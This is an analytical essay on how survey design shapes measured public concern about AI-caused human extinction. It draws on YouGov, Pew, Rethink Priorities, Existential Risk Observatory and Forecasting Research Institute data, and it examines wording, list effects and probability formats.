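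In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is evidence against the idea that the question itself creates the worry, because people who had hardly thought about AI should then be the easiest to alarm. Frequent users weren't just more anxious in general, since the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Age probably explains part of the difference. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about extinction by AI, and younger people presumably used the tools more.

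### What "concerned" commits people to

Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" in YouGov's question could mean at least three things. Respondents might be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost everyone should be concerned about the end of humanity in the sense that it would be terrible, including people who think it will never happen.

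To separate these meanings, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how much they worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The public seemed much calmer than in YouGov's poll from the same month, which produced the 46% figure, even though Elsey and Moss asked about every negative effect of AI and not only extinction. YouGov had also asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without setting a time limit, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and when they asked about the next ten years, 9% did.

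Daily worry is a demanding test, however, and Elsey and Moss admit that they had nothing to compare their result with, because they did not ask how much people worried each day about nuclear war or climate change. People can also support strong precautions against a danger, such as fire, without worrying about it every day.

They also checked whether people were misreporting their own views by asking them to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. People who are embarrassed to admit a belief may still be candid about how common it is. The median guess was 13%, somewhat above the 9% who said they held this view themselves. If people had been exaggerating their fears to please the pollster, we would expect the guesses to be lower than the direct answers. The difference is small and people may be bad at guessing, but the result does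 not support the sceptics' claim that polls overstate fear.

### A statement written for signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults from an online panel. An estimated 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

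A sentence that works well as an open letter can make a poor survey question. This one presupposes a risk of extinction. Hardly anyone opposes "mitigating" such a risk, and the sentence mentions no trade-offs. Because it calls only for "a" priority, respondents can agree without ranking anything else lower. It also combines several claims, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous but less so than nuclear war has no obvious answer.

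Rethink Priorities varied whether the agreeing or disagreeing options came first, which guards against people picking whatever is at the top. Changing the order doesn't control for acquiescence, because respondents had only one statement to react to. Testing for acquiescence would require giving another random group the opposite statement, as Schuman and Presser did with statements about crime.

When the same respondents were asked about daily worry, 68% said they worried at most "only a little bit". Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 27% of adults must have endorsed making it a global priority to prevent extinction from AI while worrying little or not at all about AI. It is reasonable to hold both views, but the 59% does not show that most Americans are frightened. Rethink Priorities itself cautions that people who agree with the statement may not support policies that would actually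 make AI as high a priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

A follow-up survey asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed, and coders sorted their reasons, some under more than one heading. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, 22% thought it was not a threat yet, and about 9% said humans would keep control of it. Fewer than 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

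The largest group of objectors disputed AI's place in the ranking, and some of them may well support action on the risk. Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war makes it seem more serious, but also gives people a reason to disagree with the statement. This may help explain why young adults were the most concerned about extinction in YouGov's poll, yet Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the statement among those aged 18 to 24. In the follow-up, 43% of the younger half of the objectors cited other priorities, often climate change, compared with 28% of the older half. Some young people may worry about AI but still object to a list of global threats that omits climate change.

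### Who writes the questions, and who tests them

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suggested the effective altruism movement had influenced how a survey by the research group AI Impacts framed its questions about existential risk from AI. The movement has paid for much of the campaigning on that risk, and AI Impacts had received money from a fund linked to it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's efforts to raise awareness of AI safety, said that some people in AI felt the focus on existential risk came at the expense of other issues.

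That survey questioned AI researchers, not the public, so it is only indirectly relevant to opinion polls. A sponsor's interest is a reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Rethink Priorities, which publishes its surveys on the Effective Altruism Forum, produced some of the best evidence the sceptics have.

A more general criticism is that researchers seldom test their questions before using them. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers that surveyed the public about AI. Thirty-eight reported no testing of the study materials before data collection, and fifteen did not disclose who had paid for the work. Only one paper reported several rounds of the same survey, and one other compared answers before and after an election, so the literature offers little on how opinions change. Testing a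 question about extinction could show researchers that respondents interpret "concerned" in different ways, or that many of them are picturing a film.

The review gives the sceptics only limited support. Tahaei and colleagues left out organisations such as Pew and Gallup, which produce many of the best-known figures. They were also more concerned about Western assumptions and vague claims of "representative" samples than about exaggerated fear. Using untested questions can hide public worry just as easily as create it.

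### AI among other dangers

Survey respondents can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about AI. Rankings avoid this problem by comparing AI with other risks. The earliest ranking cited here comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Each respondent rated some of 15 global risks for likelihood and impact.

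| Poll | Task | Where AI came | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Rate the likelihood of 15 global risks | Joint last, average 45% | Natural disasters, average 69% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Rate concern about nine causes of extinction | Fifth, 46% concerned | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Pick the single most likely cause of extinction | Last of five named causes, 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
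| YouGov, August 2025 | Pick up to three of 11 causes of extinction | Fifth, 16% | Nuclear war, 55% |

AI never ranks near the top, whatever the format, so a figure of 46% or 73% is not proof that the public sees AI as the main threat to humanity.

How far AI trails nuclear risks depends heavily on how the question is asked, though. In April 2023, nuclear weapons led AI by 66% to 46% when people rated each cause separately, and nuclear war led by more than ten to one when they could pick only one. Someone who considers nuclear war slightly more likely than an AI disaster would pick nuclear war, and the result would not record their concern about AI. The 4% who picked AI is therefore a poor measure of how many people worry about it, just as the 46% is a poor measure of how many put it first.

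Zhang and Dafoe's ranking also needs careful interpretation. Their item, "harmful consequences of AI", covers far more than catastrophe, and respondents gave it an average likelihood of 45%, which is hardly dismissive. AI scored lower on impact than every other item except a failure to address climate change. The spread of infectious diseases ranked twelfth of 15 for likelihood two years before the COVID-19 pandemic, so a low rank reflects what people had in mind in 2018 and is a poor guide to what was coming.

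YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* reports that the share of Britons who chose robots or AI among their three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. The earlier polls also listed AI, so its inclusion as an option cannot explain the rise. Yet Britons were no more likely in 2023 than a year earlier to expect a human extinction event. AI seems to have become a more common choice without making people more fearful overall, which is roughly what a sceptic would predict.

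The newest figure in the table, 16% for the United States in August 2025, predates the 2026 news about rogue AI agents, so AI may no longer rank fifth.

### AI among other issues

The sceptics' strongest numbers come from more recent rankings of political issues. Jain reports that in The Argument's poll, 25% of registered voters thought extinction by AI was likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of the 27% who thought extinction was likely. Only about 2% of voters thought extinction was likely and also listed AI, so most of the 6% who listed AI seem to have had other reasons.

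AI also ranks low when survey questions are open-ended. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 2,779 registered voters between 6 and 12 July 2026 which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform at 9% and immigration at 7%. Pew listed the answers given by at least 4% of voters, and none was about AI. In Gallup's series on the country's most important problem, 31% of Americans named an economic problem in September and 1% named technology.

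Early in 2026, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by the political data firm Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 29th in importance on a closed list of 39 issues, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In a January survey of 8,559 people for the same presentation, 69% expected AI that became more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. Blue Rose tests campaign messages for their effect on support for Democrats, and its presentation argues for a populist economic programme on AI, so the firm had little reason to play down the issue.

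Twenty-ninth place can still put AI ahead of prominent issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, which also draws on Blue Rose's polling, reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. A rank also depends on how the pollster divides up the list. If groceries, rent and petrol are separate items, AI can rank two places lower than it would on a list with a single item for the cost of living, even if people's opinions are the same.

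The sceptical argument can go too far here. In July, Gallup recorded 1% for the environment, pollution and climate change together, 1% for terrorism, and less than half a percent for guns. Few people would conclude that Americans have no real feelings about guns or that their fear of terrorism is an artefact of polling. A low rank can show that a headline presenting fear of AI as a priority is misleading but, as with health care, it doesn't make the stated worry insincere, because people can sincerely worry about something while thinking more about the price of food.

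Politics also affects how high an issue ranks. Tyson observes that there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the top issues in a busy period. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 subjects Daniller and colleagues asked about. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Voters hear about immigration constantly because the parties fight over it. If the parties began to fight over AI, its rank could rise without any change in how dangerous people thought it was.

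Jain doesn't treat the present ranking as permanent either. He compares AI with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States until 2022. Overturning it was unpopular in advance, he says, but the polls gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. In June 2026, the *AI Safety Majority Report* from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. But those voters were making a forecast about politics in general, and agreeing with it takes as little commitment as saying "somewhat concerned".

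## The case that polls understate it

Sceptics rely on low figures, such as AI's 29th place among political issues or the 1% of Americans who name technology in Gallup polling. Those figures also come from questionnaires, and some researchers think common designs give respondents little chance to express concern about catastrophe. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, warn that a fixed list can lead people to consider some dangers and ignore others. The Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to raise public awareness of the danger, argues that many more people now connect AI with human extinction than did a few years ago.

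The case that polls understate concern about catastrophic AI risk can be pieced together from several studies. Many lists of risks leave out loss of control or reduce it to one oddly worded item. Pollsters divide everyday harms into many items but give catastrophe only one. Questions about what worries people "personally" or "in your daily life" exclude a rare event that would hit everyone at once. People also seldom mention a danger they haven't experienced unless they are asked about it.

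### Missing and odd items

When a survey asks people to choose from a list of risks, nobody can choose one that isn't listed. Annenberg's survey, for example, left out catastrophe. Inviting people to name something else would probably not help much, since most respondents in Schuman and Scott's experiment ignored that invitation.

When a list does mention control, the wording may steer people towards a milder risk. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh. Its description used examples such as software that chooses advertisements and picks the next video on YouTube, with people gradually making fewer decisions. Someone could be very worried about that without ever having imagined an AI system that resists being switched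 off, or could fear such a system but not mind software making more everyday choices.

Other wordings sound like science fiction. Anthropic's list of 20 harms included AI "going rogue". YouGov (2022) asked Britons to select up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that combined robots and artificial intelligence in one item and also included "the bees dying out" and "a religious apocalypse". A respondent who fears that a company will lose control of its software may not recognise that fear in the word "robots". Without a split-sample test of a plainer version, though, nobody can say by how many percentage points such wording lowers measured concern.

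### Splitting and merging

The number of items a pollster gives to each kind of harm can change which kind ranks first. In an invented example, 100 people can each choose three worries from a list. Sixty worry most about deception, then loss of control, then job loss. Another 25 put loss of control first, then privacy, then bias. The remaining 15 choose privacy, job loss and bias.

One pollster lists deception as a single item, while another splits it into phone scams, fake videos and false news. In the second poll, the 60 people who worry most about deception choose all three items.

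| Item (invented figures) | People choosing it, deception as one item | People choosing it, deception split in three |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 85 | 25 |
| Job loss | 75 | 15 |
| Deception | 60 | not listed |
| Phone scams | not listed | 60 |
| Fake videos | not listed | 60 |
| False news | not listed | 60 |
| Privacy | 40 | 40 |
| Bias | 40 | 40 |

Loss of control falls from first place to sixth, although nobody has changed their mind. Real lists often divide everyday harms this finely. Clearer Thinking had separate items for misinformation, low-quality AI content, plagiarism and people who use AI but pretend they haven't. Its respondents rated every item, so the items did not compete for a limited number of choices, but they would if a pollster asked people to choose three items from the same list.

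Splitting an everyday harm into several options can also move catastrophic risk up the ranking. If the same 100 people could choose only one worry from the shorter list, 60 would choose deception and 25 would choose loss of control. On the longer list, the 60 might divide equally among scams, fake videos and false news, with 20 each, and loss of control would come first with 25. A long list of everyday harms pushes catastrophic risk down the ranking most when people can choose several options and pick near-duplicates.

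Real people may not do that very often. In the British open-ended study, Elsey and Moss found that respondents who named nuclear weapons were less likely to name war as well, and those who named climate change were less likely to name other environmental problems. They seem to have treated each pair as one danger and used their remaining answers for something else. Climate change came first at 58%, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. When Elsey and Moss merged those weapons with war in general, the combined category reached 75%, compared with 65% for a combined environmental category. The finer categories had lowered the percentages for these other risks, so they did not lower AI's ranking.

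A small change to YouGov's 2022 list could have changed which risk came first. Nuclear war beat climate change by 43% to 42%, while 16% chose the bees dying out. A single item covering both environmental risks would have come first if at least two of those 16 points came from people who had not also chosen climate change.

The idea that a three-answer limit keeps some people from naming AI has better support. In the British study, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. This surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. One explanation they offer is that these voters were much less likely to name climate change, so more of them had an answer left for a less obvious risk. They urge caution about the pattern. If this explanation is right, some supporters of other parties may have ranked AI fourth, which the survey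 could not record.

The public can also rank AI low on a short list of risks and still want precautions against it. YouGov (2023) found that only 17% of Britons put AI among the most likely causes of extinction, but 64% wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. However, respondents give up nothing by saying they want a plan, and 62% wanted one for meteorites.

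### Questions about people's own lives

Asking people about their own lives is a poor way to measure concern about an event that would affect everyone but has never happened. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. asked the same people how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern, compared with 55% for society. Of the respondents, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

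The study can't show how much a personal wording lowers concern about catastrophe in particular, because it covered all of AI's effects and because answering both questions may have encouraged people to draw a contrast. But hardly anyone expressed more concern under the personal wording, so a poll that asks only about personal worry is likely to produce a lower figure.

Asking about worry in "daily life" raises a similar problem, because people can think AI is dangerous without worrying about it every day. In a survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's effects on them and on society. Fifty-six percent answered "only a little bit" or "not at all". About half the sample also rated statements from −3 to +3, and a statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. The tendency to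 agree with survey statements probably raised that score, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a statement in favour of accelerating AI averaged −0.3.

### What people write without a list

The longest-running evidence on which risks people name unprompted comes from the Existential Risk Observatory. It asks people to list three events, "in order of probability", that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It recruits about 300 adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English through Prolific, a website for paid studies. An answer counts as naming AI if it mentions AI, robots or computers, but not if it mentions only technology.

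In December 2022, 7% named AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in a 2026 wave, after what the Existential Risk Observatory calls "the rogue AI summer". With 300 respondents, chance alone could move each figure by roughly three to five points. That could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 34%.

The group calls its method rough. Some participants don't take every question seriously and some contradict themselves, so the group doesn't consider the 24% or the 34% very meaningful alone and trusts the trend more. The wording has stayed the same, although the mix of people on Prolific may have changed over four years.

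After the December 2025 results, readers objected that listing AI among the top three extinction risks doesn't show how probable someone thinks it is. A person who considers extinction almost impossible may still list AI to fill the third space. Another may think AI quite likely to end humanity but leave it out because war, a pandemic and climate change seem likelier still. The Existential Risk Observatory accepted this logic but doubted that it made much difference, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. It had also tried asking for probabilities, and many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any extinction risk from AI.

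The British study gives some reason to doubt that reply. About 1,300 of its 1,452 respondents named exactly three causes, so most people can fill the space without naming AI, whether or not they worry about what they write. The objection therefore limits the series, which tracks how readily people connect AI with extinction but reveals little about how likely they think extinction is.

Elsey and Moss borrowed the Observatory's format because it picks up what comes to mind spontaneously and stops people choosing a risk they had never heard of. They also used a larger sample and weighted it to match the British adult population. They found 9%, compared with the 15% the Observatory had found among Americans a few months earlier. The two surveys differ in country, weighting and coding. Elsey and Moss had a separate category for technology in general, where a reply like "computers" would presumably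 have gone.

An open question can miss risks that people would call likely if an interviewer asked about them directly. It is also expensive. Rethink Priorities was asked to add the question to its much larger tracking survey but decided that open comments would take too much time and money. Cost is one reason so many published figures come from surveys that give people a list of risks.

Lack of experience doesn't fully explain why people leave AI out. A quarter of the British respondents named an asteroid, a solar flare or some other cosmic event, and few of them can have lived through one that threatened humanity. They may have got the idea from school or from films, which have also depicted dangerous AI. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the replies to its open question about AI's risks mentioned *The Terminator*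 or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She suggested that such films had primed people long before chatbots existed. If so, many people already have the idea of rogue AI, and whether they mention it may depend on whether a survey gives them a reason to.

Longer conversations seem to give people more opportunity to raise severe AI risks. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,263 British adults, starting with what they would want to say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. People raised serious or large-scale harm in 26% of the interviews, a theme that covered loss of human control, military use and threats to humanity's existence. Jobs came up in 31% and privacy in 18%. In Pew's survey, by comparison, about one in ten American adults rated AI's risks as high and gave human control as a reason.

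The opening question did not mention catastrophe, so the 26% is useful evidence that some worry goes unrecorded when people have only one line to write on. But the interviewer could ask up to 12 questions and adapted them to each person's answers, so its follow-ups may have led some people to the subject. The sample was also not representative, since all the participants had chosen to chat with an AI about AI.

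### Separating likelihood from impact

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking separately how likely an event is and how bad it would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that did this with 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts who had written papers for leading machine-learning conferences.

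Each person saw 18 scenarios in random order, one to a page. They used sliders to rate each scenario's likelihood "in the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and its impact on society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Three scenarios described the largest dangers: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and an AI system that overtakes the world's governments and rules in a way most people reject. The last describes losing control much more clearly than a sentence about video recommendations does.

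Both voters and experts considered these three existential scenarios much less likely and much more damaging than the others. Voters thought the three were more likely than experts did, and they rated AI's risks higher overall on both likelihood and impact. Catastrophe would have ranked near the bottom in a poll about likelihood alone and near the top in a poll about severity alone.

Even this design may give catastrophe too little weight. A voter might rate a loss of privacy as 70% likely with an impact of 50 out of 100, and extinction as 10% likely with an impact of 100. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 35 for privacy and 10 for extinction. But the scale stops at 100, so extinction can count as only twice as bad as the loss of privacy. If the voter considers it even eight times as bad, extinction should score 40 and rank above privacy.

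Other features of the survey may have pushed the ratings up. Before the first scenario, for example, respondents read the leading statement that advanced AI "is expected to transform society" in the coming decades as it outperforms humans at more and more tasks. The comparison with experts is also weak, because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed agreed to take part. The contrast between likelihood and impact is more reliable because it appears within each group.

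### When silence means little concern

Sceptics can reply that people who don't mention catastrophe may not be worried about it. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not the researchers' main concern. Most AI researchers have surely heard the argument that AI could end humanity, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their answers. But the question asked only for the greatest worry, so the answers don't distinguish researchers who ranked extinction second from those who thought it absurd.

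Adding an item to a survey can also create the concern it seems to reveal. Few people would conclude from Schuman and Scott's experiment that most of the country was already preoccupied with the four neglected problems on their list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, according to Scientific American. He argued that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

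A missing survey question also cannot explain every low figure. Even in Jain's poll, which asked directly about extinction, few voters put AI among their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to mobilise the public, found that existential risk was the weakest theme in its message tests, which counts against the idea that people would care about the subject if someone simply raised it.

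The argument about omission still holds despite these replies, because a poll that never offers catastrophe as an option can't show whether people are calm or alarmed about it. The Observatory's series is harder for sceptics to dismiss, since its respondents wrote down AI without being prompted. It also complicates the idea that lists always inflate concern. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose robots or AI from YouGov's list of extinction causes, and four months later 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI with no list. News in between and the kind of people who use Prolific may explain some of that difference, so isolating the effect of the list would require a split-sample experiment.

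## Whether people hold a probability of AI catastrophe

Sceptics and their critics disagree first about whether people hold any belief about AI catastrophe that a survey could measure. Sceptics suspect that many respondents make up an answer on the spot (a "non-attitude"). Their critics can point to people who name AI as a threat to humanity without being prompted, though someone can name a danger without having a view on how likely it is. The most direct way to look for such a view is to ask for a number. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked the same group of people in two ways, the typical answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

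### Two answers from the same people

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chances of various global disasters. It also asked 912 college graduates similar questions. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and those of the experts (6% and 3%).

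In a follow-up, the institute asked members of the same sample to fill in the X in "1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | The same figure as odds | Median when asked for "1 in X", with examples | Difference |
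|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

A government that took these numbers literally would reach very different conclusions depending on which one it used. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

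Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He suspects that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a *New York Times* journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%.

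On this account, people do believe something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", but they have trouble turning that belief into a number. This happens in the last of the four steps Tourangeau and Rasinski described, when people fit a judgement to the options offered. Someone could express the same vague belief as 2% on one questionnaire and 1 in 30 million on another without changing their mind. This account is more charitable to respondents than the idea that they have no opinion, but it gives no more reason to trust their numbers.

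The ratio of the median for AI to the median for extinction from any cause hardly changed between the two versions. It was two-fifths in the first and half in the second. Medians don't add up the way probabilities do, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that people had a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of them is.

### Odds, examples or both

The follow-up results may reflect *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, as many readers concluded. But the institute both replaced percentages with odds and added examples, and people had already thought about the subject once, so the results could have other causes.

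Either change could plausibly have lowered the estimates. People mostly see percentages in settings such as election forecasts, where they range from about 5 to 95, and "1 in X" in settings such as lotteries, where X is huge. A person who wants to say "very unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other, even with no examples. Alternatively, respondents may have inferred from the examples of lightning deaths and future presidents that the institute expected tiny numbers, or the examples may have reminded them how unlikely rare events can be.

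Karger reports some evidence that the examples affected people's answers. When the institute removed the examples with the lowest odds and asked again, several people chose the lowest remaining number. He notes that they may have been badly calibrated or may have been trying to say that the risk was as low as the form allowed.

There is also evidence that the answer format alone affects estimates. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments on unlikely hazards, none of them about AI. People answered some questions as "1 in x" and others as "x in 100,000", and the format strongly affected the size of their estimates. Showing people the odds of other risks did not shrink that effect, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while changing estimates of more common hazards less. If the same holds for extinction,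 both of the institute's changes probably contributed to the drop, in unknown proportions.

Researchers could separate them with a split-sample experiment that randomly assigns new respondents to one of six versions of the question. Only two of these versions resemble anything in the institute's surveys.

| Answer format | No examples | Examples of common events only | Examples of common and very rare events |
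|---|---|---|---|
| "___ percent" | As in the first survey | New | New |
| "1 in ___" | New | New | As in the follow-up |

Comparing the two cells in the first column would show the effect of the format, and comparing cells along a row would show the effect of the examples. The middle column would show whether examples of any kind lower the answers or only examples of rare events do. Researchers would have to write each example in its row's format, so the risk from lightning would appear as about 0.0003% in the top row.

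Such an experiment would not show which version produced the most accurate estimates, because nobody knows the true probability of extinction. To test accuracy, researchers need hazards with known death rates. Karger tried this informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but it shows that an anchor can also provide useful information.

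The institute has since begun to study the problem more systematically. In a post written with the institute, Avital Morris explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The post proposes testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they can judge them correctly in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. By September 2024, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger did not yet know whether further data would confirm this.

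### When the wording makes no difference

Some wording changes have had no visible effect. In July 2018, 395 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, typed in the percentage chance of human extinction over three periods. Some saw the phrase "go extinct" and others "be wiped out", which sounds more violent and suggests an attacker, but the answers did not differ significantly. Across both groups, the medians were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years.

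The typical answers rose with the length of the period, as they should. The 5% for the next century also matches what the institute's college graduates later gave for extinction by 2100. So percentages can be repeatable, but that could be because people hold a steady belief or because they habitually write "5" when they mean "unlikely".

The answers suggest that habit plays a part. For the 50-year question, 34% of respondents typed 0 and 19% typed 1, while only 5% gave an answer in between. Most people seem to have rounded to a whole number, which almost rules out answers in the range where the institute's later ones fell. People can still give small answers in the percentage format, since the median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001% in the institute's first survey.

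Respondents in 2018 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, with a median of 80 for the 50-year estimate and 65 for the 100-year one. Yet 49 people volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Stated confidence is therefore a poor test of whether someone had an opinion before the survey.

Even identical wording can produce very different medians. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk about extinction in the next 50 years. Two of them used the same question and had more than 200 respondents each, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. The share of people who put the chance at 50% or more was more stable, staying between 11% and 18% across his studies.

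The median can jump like this when answers fall into two clusters. If 49 out of 99 people say 1 in 30 million and the other 50 say 2%, the median is 2%. If one person then switches from 2% to 1 in 30 million, the median becomes 1 in 30 million. The institute's 600,000-fold drop therefore doesn't mean that most respondents cut their estimates by anything like that much.

Labels on the answers matter too. Greenberg's respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. In a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Randle and Eckersley made 1% the lowest option and labelled it "No chance, almost no chance". They labelled 20% a "slight possibility", which would lead someone who thinks the danger is slight to choose that figure. On that scale, 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% of those who typed a number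 in 2018. The samples differ, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

### A lecture audience at Harvard

Surveys at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026 produced much higher numbers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then answered questions from the audience and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

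One survey, given before and after an event, took its main question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the original question, the median was 5%.

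Most of that difference probably comes from who attended the talk. Kestin and Soares also asked the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Before the talk, 93% agreed. When other surveys used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, so it wasn't representative of the public or of Harvard.

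The question had also changed in two ways. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main reasons to expect a good outcome. A person could say 5% without that assumption and 50% with it without contradicting themselves. Respondents also picked from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Only one range lay below 5%, and it was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%. Five ranges lay above 20%, so the layout may have suggested that high answers were normal.

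The ranges also exaggerate the rise in the median, which is 20 points when Kestin and Soares use the middle of each range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who did were mostly newer to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

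Before the talk, newcomers gave estimates similar to everyone else's, so a single survey at that point would have made their beliefs look just as settled. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the shift may have come from social pressure, since people had just spent an hour with a speaker arguing for a high number. Still, the pattern suggests that people who have thought about AI risk before are less swayed by arguments. It doesn't show that they are less swayed by question format, because everyone got the same one.

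### Whether experts are steadier

That distinction is relevant to the Forecasting Research Institute because its best-known numbers come from experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, thought the change of format would have affected tournament participants less than the public. Most of the experts had already formed considered views, so the questionnaire would have less influence on their answers, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

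Critics reply that a smaller effect could still be large enough to change the headlines. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold instead of 600,000-fold, their 0.38% for extinction from AI would become roughly 1 in 260,000. If the experts' 3% fell ten-thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 330,000.

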